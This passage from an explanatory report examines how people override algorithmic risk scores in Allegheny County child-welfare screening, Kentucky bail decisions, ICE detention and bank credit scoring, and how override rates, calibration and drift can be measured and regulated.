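Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone, assuming it would screen in every referral with a correct score of 15 or more. The tool alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

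| Who decided | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

When staff made decisions using the tool, the gap was much smaller than it would have been if the tool had decided alone, but almost the same as before the tool was introduced. Staff seem to have kept the tool from widening the gap, without narrowing it much.

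The choice of threshold may explain part of the difference between the staff's racial gap in screen-in rates and the tool's. Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 partly because the tool would then have screened in about as many children as staff did. In the corrected data, the tool would have screened in about 59% of Black and white children together, compared with 47% for staff. In the original data, however, the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every threshold they tested.

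Other studies found that access to scores reduced disparities. Allegheny County DHS cites work by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the gap for the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points after the tool was introduced. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on a child-protection tool, found less disproportionate investigation of Black children with low scores. However, Cheng and colleagues also cite a study of bail decisions in which judges' overrides of a risk score increased disparities.

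A smaller gap does not show that the decisions were more accurate. In the original data, 51.0% of the tool's decisions would have been accurate, compared with 46.5% of the staff's. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff, so Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. The calculation counted a screen-in as accurate if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again. An investigation can itself change the chance of either, just as treatment after a sepsis alert can change the patient's outcome.

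### Disagreement caused by different targets

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. These workers considered all the information about a referral and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens (2022), a research group's blog, gives the example of a worker who searched criminal records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker considered a prison term ten years earlier irrelevant to the child's present situation. Caseworkers in Douglas County also said they disagreed with the tool because it put too much weight on history and lacked context.

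The placement model also predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while workers had to decide whether a report warranted an investigation now. If a family with a long record is reported because a child came to school without a coat, the score may be high although the child is in no present danger. If a caller says that parents with no record left a toddler alone overnight, the score may be low although the child needs help at once. A worker who overrides both scores may be right even if both accurately predict whether the child will be removed.

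Staff would therefore sometimes override even a perfectly calibrated score, and judging every override by the outcome the tool predicts would count some good decisions as mistakes. The override rate could also fall because staff had begun to estimate that outcome instead of answering their own question. Agreement would appear to improve, but the county might lose the information its workers had been adding.

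Allegheny County DHS reports that newer versions of the tool no longer predict whether someone will report the child again, because a high score could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal from the home is still an imperfect measure of harm, since it depends on what the agency and a judge decide.

In interviews summarised in the county's review, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Both can lower the override rate without changing a screener's opinion of the case. Other screeners did not know which data the tool used and reran it with slightly different data to find out.

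### Comparing overrides of wrong and right scores

If supervisors override wrong scores more often than correct ones, that is evidence that the review is working. The overall override rate can't show whether they do. Suppose the tool labels 1,000 referrals as mandatory, 100 of them wrongly, and supervisors override 340. The middle row of the table uses the 2020 study's 43% override rate for wrong labels, but the number of wrong labels is assumed.

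| Pattern | Wrong labels overridden | Right labels overridden | Overall override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to errors | 34 of 100 (34%) | 306 of 900 (34%) | 34% |
| Similar to Allegheny | 43 of 100 (43%) | 297 of 900 (33%) | 34% |
| Strongly concentrated | 80 of 100 (80%) | 260 of 900 (29%) | 34% |

In the first row, supervisors override wrong labels no more often than correct ones. In the last row, they override most of the wrong labels. The overall override rate in a monthly report would be the same in all three cases.

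An agency can make this comparison by saving every displayed score and recalculating it after correcting the inputs. It doesn't have to wait two years for outcomes, because it is comparing two scores. The method finds only errors in the inputs. If the relation between those inputs and removal has changed, the recalculated score will be wrong too. The agency should also compare similar kinds of referral, since a fault may affect some families more than others.

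The comparison takes a long time because errors are rare. An agency would need about 370 wrong labels and as many right ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between override rates of 43% and 33% at the usual 5% significance level. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a randomised trial of wrong scores, which would create more errors to study, would not be ethically feasible.

As with medication alerts, the overall override rate depends on how researchers count. The 34% in the 2020 study is based on the labels that workers saw. Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores and a longer period, and report that supervisors screened out 21% of children with a mandatory label.

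### The tool since the fault

Version 2 replaced the first version in December 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS (2019). The county's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as still in use. The display has changed since the 2020 study. By April 2024, staff no longer saw a number for the highest and lowest scores. A "high-risk protocol" made screening in the default for scores of 18 to 20 if any child was under 16. A "low-risk protocol" made screening out the default for scores of 1 to 12 if every child was at least seven. Supervisors could override either default and did so regularly.

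The low-risk protocol could make scores that are too low harder to correct. Workers' corrections were clearest for such scores in 2016 and 2017, when there was no default decision. Now workers have to persuade a supervisor to change the default, and they cannot see whether the score was 2 or 12. The county planned to give screeners feedback on overrides that improve or weaken decisions, which might help if the county judges overrides by more than whether children are later removed from their homes.

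Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) summarises a later evaluation by Stanford researchers, which covers decisions up to March 2021. After the tool's introduction, staff investigated fewer lower-risk referrals and more higher-risk ones, but the evaluation could not fully separate the tool's effect from other changes in policy. For example, the share of investigated children whose families received services fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18% among referrals that the tool did not affect. The evaluation did not test how staff respond to wrong scores.

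Staff turnover could weaken that response. The workers in the 2020 study had previously screened without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would correct errors equally well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less-experienced workers followed scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without them. As senior workers leave, an agency's override rate may fall even if the scores and individual workers' habits stay the same. To learn whether the newer workers still catch errors, the agency would need to compare again how often wrong and right scores are overridden.

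## Bail and immigration detention: overrides that change over time

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can leave jail before trial and on what conditions. The judge may set *money bail*, which makes release depend on a payment. Many courts give judges a score for the risk of *pretrial misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Researchers could check in Allegheny County whether staff overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, and in Kentucky they could follow how judges' overrides changed over several years.

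### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. By 2011, its score counted risk factors such as missed court dates, pending cases and earlier convictions, and sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk. House Bill 463, which took effect that June, required judges to consider the score and recommended that they not set money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. An override here is a judge's decision to set money bail for one of these defendants anyway.

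Megan Stevenson, a law professor, published the first study of the law's effects in 2018, using an interrupted time series, which checks whether a trend changes when a policy begins. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

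In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median Kentucky judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Pretrial release rose by only about four percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the recommendations. The increase was smaller than the change in bail decisions because some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and left jail anyway.

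Judges may have returned to money bail out of habit, or because they saw released defendants miss court and became more cautious. Of these two causes, only the caution could have improved their overrides. The score or the mix of defendants may also have changed, and the override rate does not distinguish between these causes.

### How recommendations change decisions

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Kentucky's judges could already see a defendant's risk level before June 2011, and the state calculated it the same way afterwards. A judge who used the recommendation only to estimate risk would therefore have learned nothing from it.

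The study covers 2011 to 2013 and compares defendants who scored below 14, the only ones covered by the new recommendation, with those who scored 14 or more. Judges became about 15 percentage points more likely to set no money bail for low-scoring defendants relative to high-scoring ones, an increase of roughly half.

Some of this increase could have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates how common this was from judges' decisions around the cut-off between low and moderate risk. The label changes there but the recommendation does not, so a jump in decisions shows that judges were using the label. They appear to have used it in about 80% of cases even before the law. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions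 by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

The clearest cases support the same conclusion. Judges hardly needed a label to know that defendants with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors were low risk. Before the law, judges had spared 66% of these defendants money bail, and the recommendation raised that share by 14 or 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. The results fit this explanation but don't measure blame directly, and judges might also follow recommendations because doing so takes less effort. Either way, an institution can lower its override rate by changing what it recommends or how strongly, even if the scores and the reviewers' estimates of risk stay the same.

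### Why overrides differed by race

Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants in this group were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid it. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants.

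Across all risk levels, the racial gap in lenient bail after the law was 9.3 points. If judges had followed the recommendation exactly, the gap would still have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. Judges' departures from the recommendation therefore widened the gap by about six points.

Most of the difference in the recommendation's effect between Black and white defendants arose because judges who saw many Black defendants responded less to it, rather than because individual judges treated the two groups differently. When the analysis allowed each judge a separate response, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges' response to the recommendation was 4.1 points smaller for every 10 percentage points higher their share of Black defendants was.

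For example, suppose two judges each see 1,000 low-risk defendants. The first sees 950 white and 50 Black defendants and spares half of each group money bail. The second sees 600 white and 400 Black defendants and spares 30% of each group. Although each judge treats the two groups identically, together they spare 42% of white defendants and 32% of Black defendants.

Albright suggests that recommendations may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed places. Judges there may also have more experience, face more competitive elections or have seen more misconduct among people they released. Whatever the reason, Black defendants as a group benefited less from the law. A court system that wants to change this needs override rates by judge as well as by race, because training each judge to treat defendants of different races alike would leave most of the difference in place.

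### Misconduct that detention hides

Courts have trouble judging whether overrides are correct because they can observe pretrial misconduct only among released defendants. Banks have the same selective labels problem with rejected loan applicants.

Comparing lenient judges with strict ones can recover some of the missing information. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes such a comparison. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) applies the idea to bail and concludes that an algorithm could substantially outperform judges working alone.

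Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of them commit misconduct. The strict judge releases 700, and 119 of them commit misconduct. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should be about equally risky, so the strict judge in effect prevented 61 cases of misconduct by detaining 200 more people.

To test the score, researchers take the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and imagine detaining the 200 with the highest scores. Because the judge released all 200, the researchers know how many committed misconduct, say 90.

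| How the extra 200 are chosen | Misconduct prevented | Misconduct among the 700 released |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 140 (20%) |
| By the strict judge | 61 | 119 (17%) |
| By the score | 90 | 90 (13%) |

In this example, the strict judge does better than chance but worse than the score.

The comparison depends on random assignment, or something close to it. If the strict judge worked at night and saw more dangerous defendants, 17% misconduct might be a good result. The comparison also cannot show what would happen if the court released more people than the lenient judge does, because nobody observed how the 100 defendants whom that judge detained would have behaved if released. The score's result also depends partly on the lenient judge's skill. If that judge picked out 100 dangerous people using information that the score lacks, some of the score's apparent success comes from the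 judge.

As in Allegheny County, the person deciding may also care about a different outcome from the one researchers measure. A judge who worries mainly about violence will appear to make poor decisions if researchers count only missed hearings.

### Estimating the risk of everyone with the same score

Differences between judges can also help a court check calibration. Suppose three judges are randomly assigned defendants who each have a stated risk of 15%.

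| Judge | Defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 10% |
| Moderate | 70% | 12% |
| Lenient | 90% | 14% |

The misconduct rate among released defendants rises by two percentage points for each 20-point increase in the release rate. Extending that line to a judge who releases everyone gives 15%, which matches the stated risk. Of 100 defendants, the moderate judge releases 70, and 8.4 of these commit misconduct. If all 100 were released, 15 would commit misconduct, so the 30 detained defendants would account for the other 6.6, a risk of 22%.

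Without this correction, a change in judges' strictness could look like calibration drift, just as a change in treatment can look like drift in sepsis alerts. If all the judges went from releasing 90% of these defendants to releasing 50%, the observed-to-expected ratio would fall from 0.93 to 0.67.

The estimate is most reliable when some judges release almost everyone, because the line then needs only a short extension. But the line may not stay straight. A straight line implies that the last 10% of defendants, whom even the lenient judge detains, have a risk of 24%. If that judge recognises unusually dangerous people and their risk is actually 50%, the average for everyone is 17.6% and the score is too low. If a court has only strict judges, the line needs a much longer extension and the error could be larger.

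### How well judges override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measure how well overrides perform in bail decisions. An override in this study can be towards release or towards detention. The researchers developed quasi-experimental methods to handle selective labels, using naturally occurring variation in place of a designed experiment. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

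Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

A judge can't easily improve on a useful score by overriding it, because the judge's own information has to outweigh the difference in risk that the score already measures. Suppose a judge releases 20 people with a 40% risk of misconduct whom the algorithm would detain, and detains 20 people with a 10% risk whom it would release. If the judge chooses at random within each group, the releases lead to eight cases of misconduct on average and the detentions prevent two. The overrides therefore add six cases without releasing any more people. To break even, the judge would have to release high-scoring defendants who are as safe as the low-scoring ones detained in their place.

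Overrides near the threshold carry much less risk. If the two groups had risks of 26% and 24%, 20 random exchanges would add only 0.4 cases on average, and a little extra knowledge could make the judge's choices better than the algorithm's. Two judges with the same override rate can therefore perform very differently if one mostly overrides close cases and the other overrides extreme scores.

Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that the better judges are more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacks, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. A judge who overreacts might, for example, become stricter with everyone after one released defendant commits a widely reported crime.

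A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the score would need many cases to identify them. It would need about 1,250 released defendants in each comparison group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misconduct rates of 25% and 30% at the 5% significance level. Some judges would rank among the best by luck, so the court would also have to check their performance on later cases. The one-city study does not establish that 10% of judges elsewhere would outperform a different algorithm.

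Judges' overrides can also change quickly when their incentives do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. A court that measured overrides only in the weeks before an election would have seen agreement rise, with little benefit to public safety or court attendance.

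A jurisdiction can also remove the judge's decision for some cases. Kentucky later introduced a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without requiring bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. The estimated 0.7-point rise in rearrests was not statistically significant. No judge can override an automatic release, so a low override rate after such a change would not mean judges had come to agree with the policy. But the programme lets the state observe outcomes for people whom a judge might otherwise have kept in jail.

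### Removing a recommendation in immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain or release people who may face deportation. An override is an officer's decision to detain or release someone against the tool's recommendation. ICE removed a recommendation for leniency, whereas Kentucky added one.

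Albright cites Hausman (2024), who found that ICE's release rate fell by 50% after the tool stopped recommending release. ICE changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time, so Hausman's result cannot show how much of the fall came from removing the recommendation. The result is consistent with the Kentucky evidence that people respond to a recommendation separately from the risk estimate behind it.

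Removing a recommendation also changes what counts as an override. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people and recommends releasing 300 and detaining 700. Officers detain all 700 but release only 100 of the 300, so they override 200 recommendations, or 20%. The agency then edits the tool to recommend detention for everyone. The table shows what happens if officers keep making the same decisions and if they release half as many people, as Hausman found for ICE. The other numbers are assumed.

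| Situation | People released | Recorded override rate | Decisions against the old recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 100 | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| After the edit, same decisions | 100 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| After the edit, half as many releases | 50 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

The edit alone halves the override rate, even though officers make the same decisions as before. If officers then release fewer people, the recorded rate falls to 5%, while disagreement with the old recommendations rises to 25%. In this example, nobody's risk has changed, and the tool is no better at identifying who is dangerous or likely to disappear. But a manager who saw only the recorded rate might conclude that the tool had improved or that officers had begun to trust it.

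An agency can avoid this mistake by keeping every version of its tool, running the old version on new cases, and comparing officers' decisions with the old recommendations, as in the last column. It should also report overrides towards release separately from overrides towards detention. In the example, all 200 original overrides were decisions to detain despite a recommendation to release. After the edit, only overrides towards release are possible, so the two overall rates measure different behaviour.

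The agency can compare versions to see whether officers' decisions changed, but it needs outcomes to find out which version estimates risk better. Suppose the old tool gave the 300 people it recommended releasing a stated risk of 5%, and 5% of them would fail to appear for a hearing. The agency could make the new detention recommendation look justified by raising their stated risk to 10%. The tool would then agree with more of the officers' decisions, but its scores for these people would be twice as high as they should be.

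Fewer releases would also make the error harder to notice. If officers released 50 of these people at random, the new scores would predict five missed appearances, and the agency would observe two or three. Even if the true risk were 10%, a count of two or fewer would occur about 11% of the time. If the agency released all 300, it would expect 30 missed appearances and observe about 15, a gap that chance would rarely produce. In practice, officers do not release people at random, so the agency would also need to account for selective labels.

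## Credit scoring in banks: override tracking as a supervisory expectation

Banks observe defaults only among the applicants they lend to, just as courts observe misconduct only among the defendants they release. A bank can get the missing data more easily than a court, because it can lend to a few people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

Credit scores usually rise as risk falls, the reverse of the risk scores in earlier sections. A bank sets a *cut-off score* and by default approves applicants who score at or above it and refuses the rest. An override is an underwriter's decision against that default. In a *low-side override*, the underwriter approves an applicant below the cut-off, and in a *high-side override*, the underwriter refuses one at or above it.

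### What each kind of override reveals

*Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US supervisor of national banks, recommends separate rates for high-side overrides, where a bank refuses an applicant who scores above the cut-off, and low-side overrides, where it approves one who scores below. If 700 of 1,000 applicants score above the cut-off and the bank refuses 35 of them, its high-side override rate is 5%. If it approves 24 of the 300 below the cut-off, its low-side rate is 8%.

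The bank can judge its low-side overrides directly, because it makes the loans and sees who repays. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, gives the rule of thumb that borrowers approved through low-side overrides should perform no worse than those who scored just above the cut-off. Suppose 6% of applicants just above the cut-off default, and 8% of those just below it. An 8% default rate among low-side overrides near the cut-off would suggest that underwriters chose no better than chance, while a 5% rate would suggest that they had useful information the model lacked.

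High-side overrides can shift this benchmark. Suppose 1,000 applicants score just above the cut-off and 60 of them (6%) would default. If underwriters refuse 100, including 15 who would have defaulted, then 45 of the remaining 900 (5%) default. Low-side overrides with a default rate of 5.5% would now fail the test, although they would have passed if underwriters had refused nobody.

The bank never learns about those 15 defaults, because it did not make the loans. It cannot tell from its records whether underwriters avoided bad risks or turned away good customers. FICO suggests that a bank with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of these applicants and track their repayment. Suppose underwriters refuse 2,000 high-scoring applicants a year, the bank lends to 200 of them, and 5% of approved applicants with similar scores default. If 24 of the 200 (12%) default, the underwriters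 were recognising real risk. If only 10 (5%) default, they were losing business for no benefit. The bank has to choose the 200 at random, since underwriters would otherwise approve the applicants they doubted least.

*Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's credit-card manual for examiners, says that lending to people a bank would otherwise reject is too costly if done just to improve a model. It instead describes *reject inference*, in which modellers make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have repaid. A typical development sample contains at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants.

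The cost objection is strongest for applicants far below the cut-off. High-side applicants scored above it, and in the example the sample led to only 14 more defaults than 200 ordinary loans would have. Reject inference is also a poor substitute here. If modellers assume that refused applicants would repay as well as approved ones with the same score, they are assuming what the sample is meant to test.

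### Reasons and cut-off bands

The OCC distinguished three kinds of override by reason and expected banks to measure the performance of each. Policy overrides follow special rules for certain applications. Informational overrides use facts the model lacks, such as an applicant's large deposits at the bank. Intuitive overrides rest on a "gut feeling". FICO adds that banks should avoid vague reason codes such as "miscellaneous" because they make this analysis impossible.

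Some banks use a band of scores instead of a single cut-off and send applicants within it to an analyst. They often leave these applicants out of their override figures, a practice the OCC called inappropriate. It recommended treating the top of the band as the cut-off when counting overrides. Suppose a bank's band runs from 190 to 210, and the bank approves 24 of 300 applicants below the band and 120 of 200 within it. If it leaves out the applicants in the band, its low-side override rate is 8%. If it uses 210 as the cut-off, the rate is 144 of 500, or 29%. A bank that introduced a band and left the applicants in it out of its count could appear to have reduced its overrides even though its underwriters were making the same decisions.

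### The population stability index

According to the OCC, a borrower's creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. Banks therefore also monitor applicants' scores, which they have at once. The usual measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares the current distribution of scores with the distribution when developers built the model:

PSI = Σ_b (a_b − e_b) · ln(a_b / e_b)

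Here e_b is the share of applicants in score band b at development, and a_b is the share now. No term can be negative, so increases in some bands cannot cancel decreases in others.

| Score | At development | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| 180–199 | 20% | 26% | 0.016 |
| 200–219 | 30% | 27% | 0.003 |
| 220–239 | 25% | 17% | 0.031 |
| 240 or more | 15% | 10% | 0.020 |
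| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.139 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. This bank should investigate. With a cut-off of 200, it now refuses 46% of applicants instead of 30%, although its policy has not changed.

The usual PSI thresholds do not vary with sample size. With ten equal bands and 100 applicants a month, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.09 and push it above 0.10 in about a third of months. With 10,000 applicants a month, chance would add almost nothing.

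The FDIC's manual says the index helps to measure erosion in a model's predictive power, but its formula doesn't include loan outcomes. If applicants in each band still default as often as before, the scores in the table are still calibrated despite a PSI of 0.139. The bank may still lose more money than it planned. The OCC described mailed credit offers that weaker applicants accepted more often than expected. Suppose a bank expects half its new borrowers to come from a group with a 2% default rate and half from a group with a 6% rate, so it plans for 4%. If 80% come from the riskier group, the overall rate is 5.2%, even though the model predicted each group's rate correctly.

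The index can also stay at zero while the risk of default doubles. In another OCC example, a score of 200 initially corresponds to 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later to only 30. The chance of default has risen from 1.6% to 3.2%, but if the same shift occurs at every score, the ranking is unchanged. The distribution of applicants' scores need not change either. The OCC noted that developers often call a model valid as long as it still ranks risk, so a bank could keep using this one without realising that its loans had become twice as risky.

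The bank can restore the original odds by raising its cut-off. On a scale where every 20 points double the odds of repayment, it would have to raise the cut-off from 200 to 220. If scores followed the table's development distribution, the bank would then refuse another 30% of applicants. It has to compare predicted and actual defaults to find out that it needs to make this change.

### Back-testing predicted defaults

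*Back-testing* compares a model's predictions with outcomes from a period that developers did not use to build it. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) prescribe a version called the Jeffreys test for banks that the European Central Bank supervises. Suppose a rating grade contains N borrowers, each with a stated probability of default PD, and D of them default within a year. The test calculates

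p = F(PD; D + ½, N − D + ½)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution with those two parameters. A small p is evidence that the stated probability is too low. The test is one-sided, so it will not flag a model that overstates risk.

Suppose a grade's stated probability of default is 1.6% but the true risk has doubled to 3.2%. With 1,000 borrowers and 32 defaults, p is below 0.001. With 200 borrowers and six defaults, it is about 0.07, so a bank using the usual 5% level would miss the change. The test assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so a low p may reflect one bad year rather than a probability that is wrong on average.

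The ECB applies the test to the final probability, which includes analysts' overrides and any safety margins. Good overrides can therefore hide a drifting model. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% risk when their true average risk is 3%. Analysts recognise 250 of them as riskier and raise their stated risk to 6%. The average stated risk is now 3%, and the bank passes the test. If those analysts left, the error would reappear in the final ratings. A bank can find the error earlier by also testing the model's probabilities before anyone changes them.

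### American guidance from 1997 to 2026

The OCC's 1997 bulletin listed "excessive overrides" among the problems examiners had seen, alongside poorly trained staff and models used on applicants they were not developed for. Its appendix warned that too many overrides negate the use of a scoring model. The OCC told banks to set maximum override rates and phase out overrides that they could not show to be effective. It gave no universal limit, because a reasonable rate depends on the product, on whether the score determines the decision or only informs it, and on how recently the bank adopted the model.

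The appendix also told examiners to look for discrimination in overrides. They could compare applicants approved by override with refused applicants from a protected group who had similar scores. The result would depend on how evenly a bank applied overrides, not how often, so a bank with few overrides could still fail.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on models in 2011. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, with small changes, as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance treats overrides mainly as evidence about the model. Under it, banks should evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases perform. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, is often a sign that the model needs revision or redevelopment.

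Overrides that consistently improve on the model's predictions are stronger evidence that the model needs revision than a high override rate is. Suppose a bank approves low-scoring applicants with large deposits, and 2% of them default when the model predicted 8%. The underwriters have found a useful predictor, which the bank can add to the model. A high rate alone might mean only that underwriters have an incentive to disagree with the model. The FDIC text warns that people are less likely to challenge a model's result when it benefits them. A loan officer whose pay depends on the number of loans would therefore be more likely to challenge refusals than approvals, however good the model was.

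On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the 1997 bulletin and its appendix. The replacement, published by the Federal Reserve as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps ongoing monitoring and the comparison of predictions with outcomes but has no passage on overrides. It also lets banks decide how often to conduct reviews, whereas the 2011 guidance recommended at least one a year. In the accompanying letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says it expects the guidance to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets.

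The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. An American bank could therefore stop tracking overrides without being criticised for departing from the guidance, but it would find it harder to tell whether its underwriters or its model had changed.

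The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving, but it covers other machine-learning models. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would have to work out suitable controls from its general risk-management practices. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

### Stricter rules elsewhere

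European law requires banks to analyse overrides if they use their own ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold. Article 172(3) of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), in the version that applied in the United Kingdom in January 2024, requires these banks to document when staff may override a rating and who approves the override. They must also analyse how loans with overridden ratings perform, including separately for each person responsible.

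Analysing overrides by person could identify analysts with poor judgement, as the Kentucky data could identify judges who responded differently to recommendations. But defaults are rare, so a bank usually needs several years of data before drawing a conclusion about one person. An analyst who overrides 50 ratings a year, each with a 2% risk of default, would see one default a year on average, and three or more would occur by chance in about 8% of years.

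The regulation covers overrides of a model's inputs as well as its outputs. Systems that count only changed decisions miss input overrides. For example, an underwriter who wants to approve a low-scoring applicant could raise the income estimate until the score passed the cut-off, and the bank would record the approval as agreement with the model.

*Input and Output Overrides*, a rule of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires banks to limit how often and how far staff override a model, and to have risk managers review business lines' overrides before they take effect. If staff frequently and materially override a model, the bank must recalibrate or replace it. Under the American guidance of 2011, a high override rate was only a likely sign of trouble. The Emirati rule is easier to enforce. It also requires banks to investigate whether a weakness in the model caused the overrides,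 but it makes no exception for models found to be sound, so a bank could have to replace a sound model because its staff were wrong.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. It divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is usually both.

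- **Human oversight by design (Article 14).** The provider must design the system so that people can monitor it effectively, understand its limits, and disregard or reverse its output. It must also help them remain aware of automation bias.
- **Oversight in use (Article 26).** The deployer must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell the provider about serious problems. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law.
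- **Post-market monitoring (Article 72).** The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

None of these articles sets a maximum override rate or a calibration test. Bank supervisors warn about excessive overrides, so a very low override rate might satisfy the OCC's 1997 bulletin. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, however, the same rate could raise doubts about whether reviewers were exercising any judgement.

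Amendments to the Act have given banks more time to prepare. They took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and moved the application date for this class of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the affected uses. Systems already on the market by the new date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that corrects a drifting model may therefore have to decide whether the correction is a significant design change.

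### An audit protocol for drift in credit models

A bank that finds drift has to know whether recalibration will be enough or the model needs rebuilding. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests for this, with thresholds and decision rules fixed before anyone interprets the results. The labels are *proxies* because default on a granted loan stands in for creditworthiness, which nobody observes directly.

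They tried the protocol on public data from LendingClub, an American lending platform. They trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. In a separate comparison within 2013, they trained models on debt-consolidation loans and tested them on credit-card loans.

The protocol checks ranking and calibration, and whether each input's association with default has changed. It also measures an *oracle gap* by training a second model on the newer loans and comparing its AUROC with the old model's on the same held-out loans. A large gap means the new data contain a relation that the old model missed. A *positive control* adds artificial drift to check whether the tests can detect it.

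| Rule | Pattern | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stable ranking, small oracle gap, stable inputs | No evidence of strong drift in the relation between inputs and default |
| B | Poor calibration, mostly corrected by a new intercept | The main problem is a changed base rate |
| C | Stable ranking, but a large oracle gap or unstable inputs | Part of the relation may have changed while other predictors preserve the ranking |
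| D | Calibration still poor after correction, and a large oracle gap | Both the base rate and the relation may have changed |
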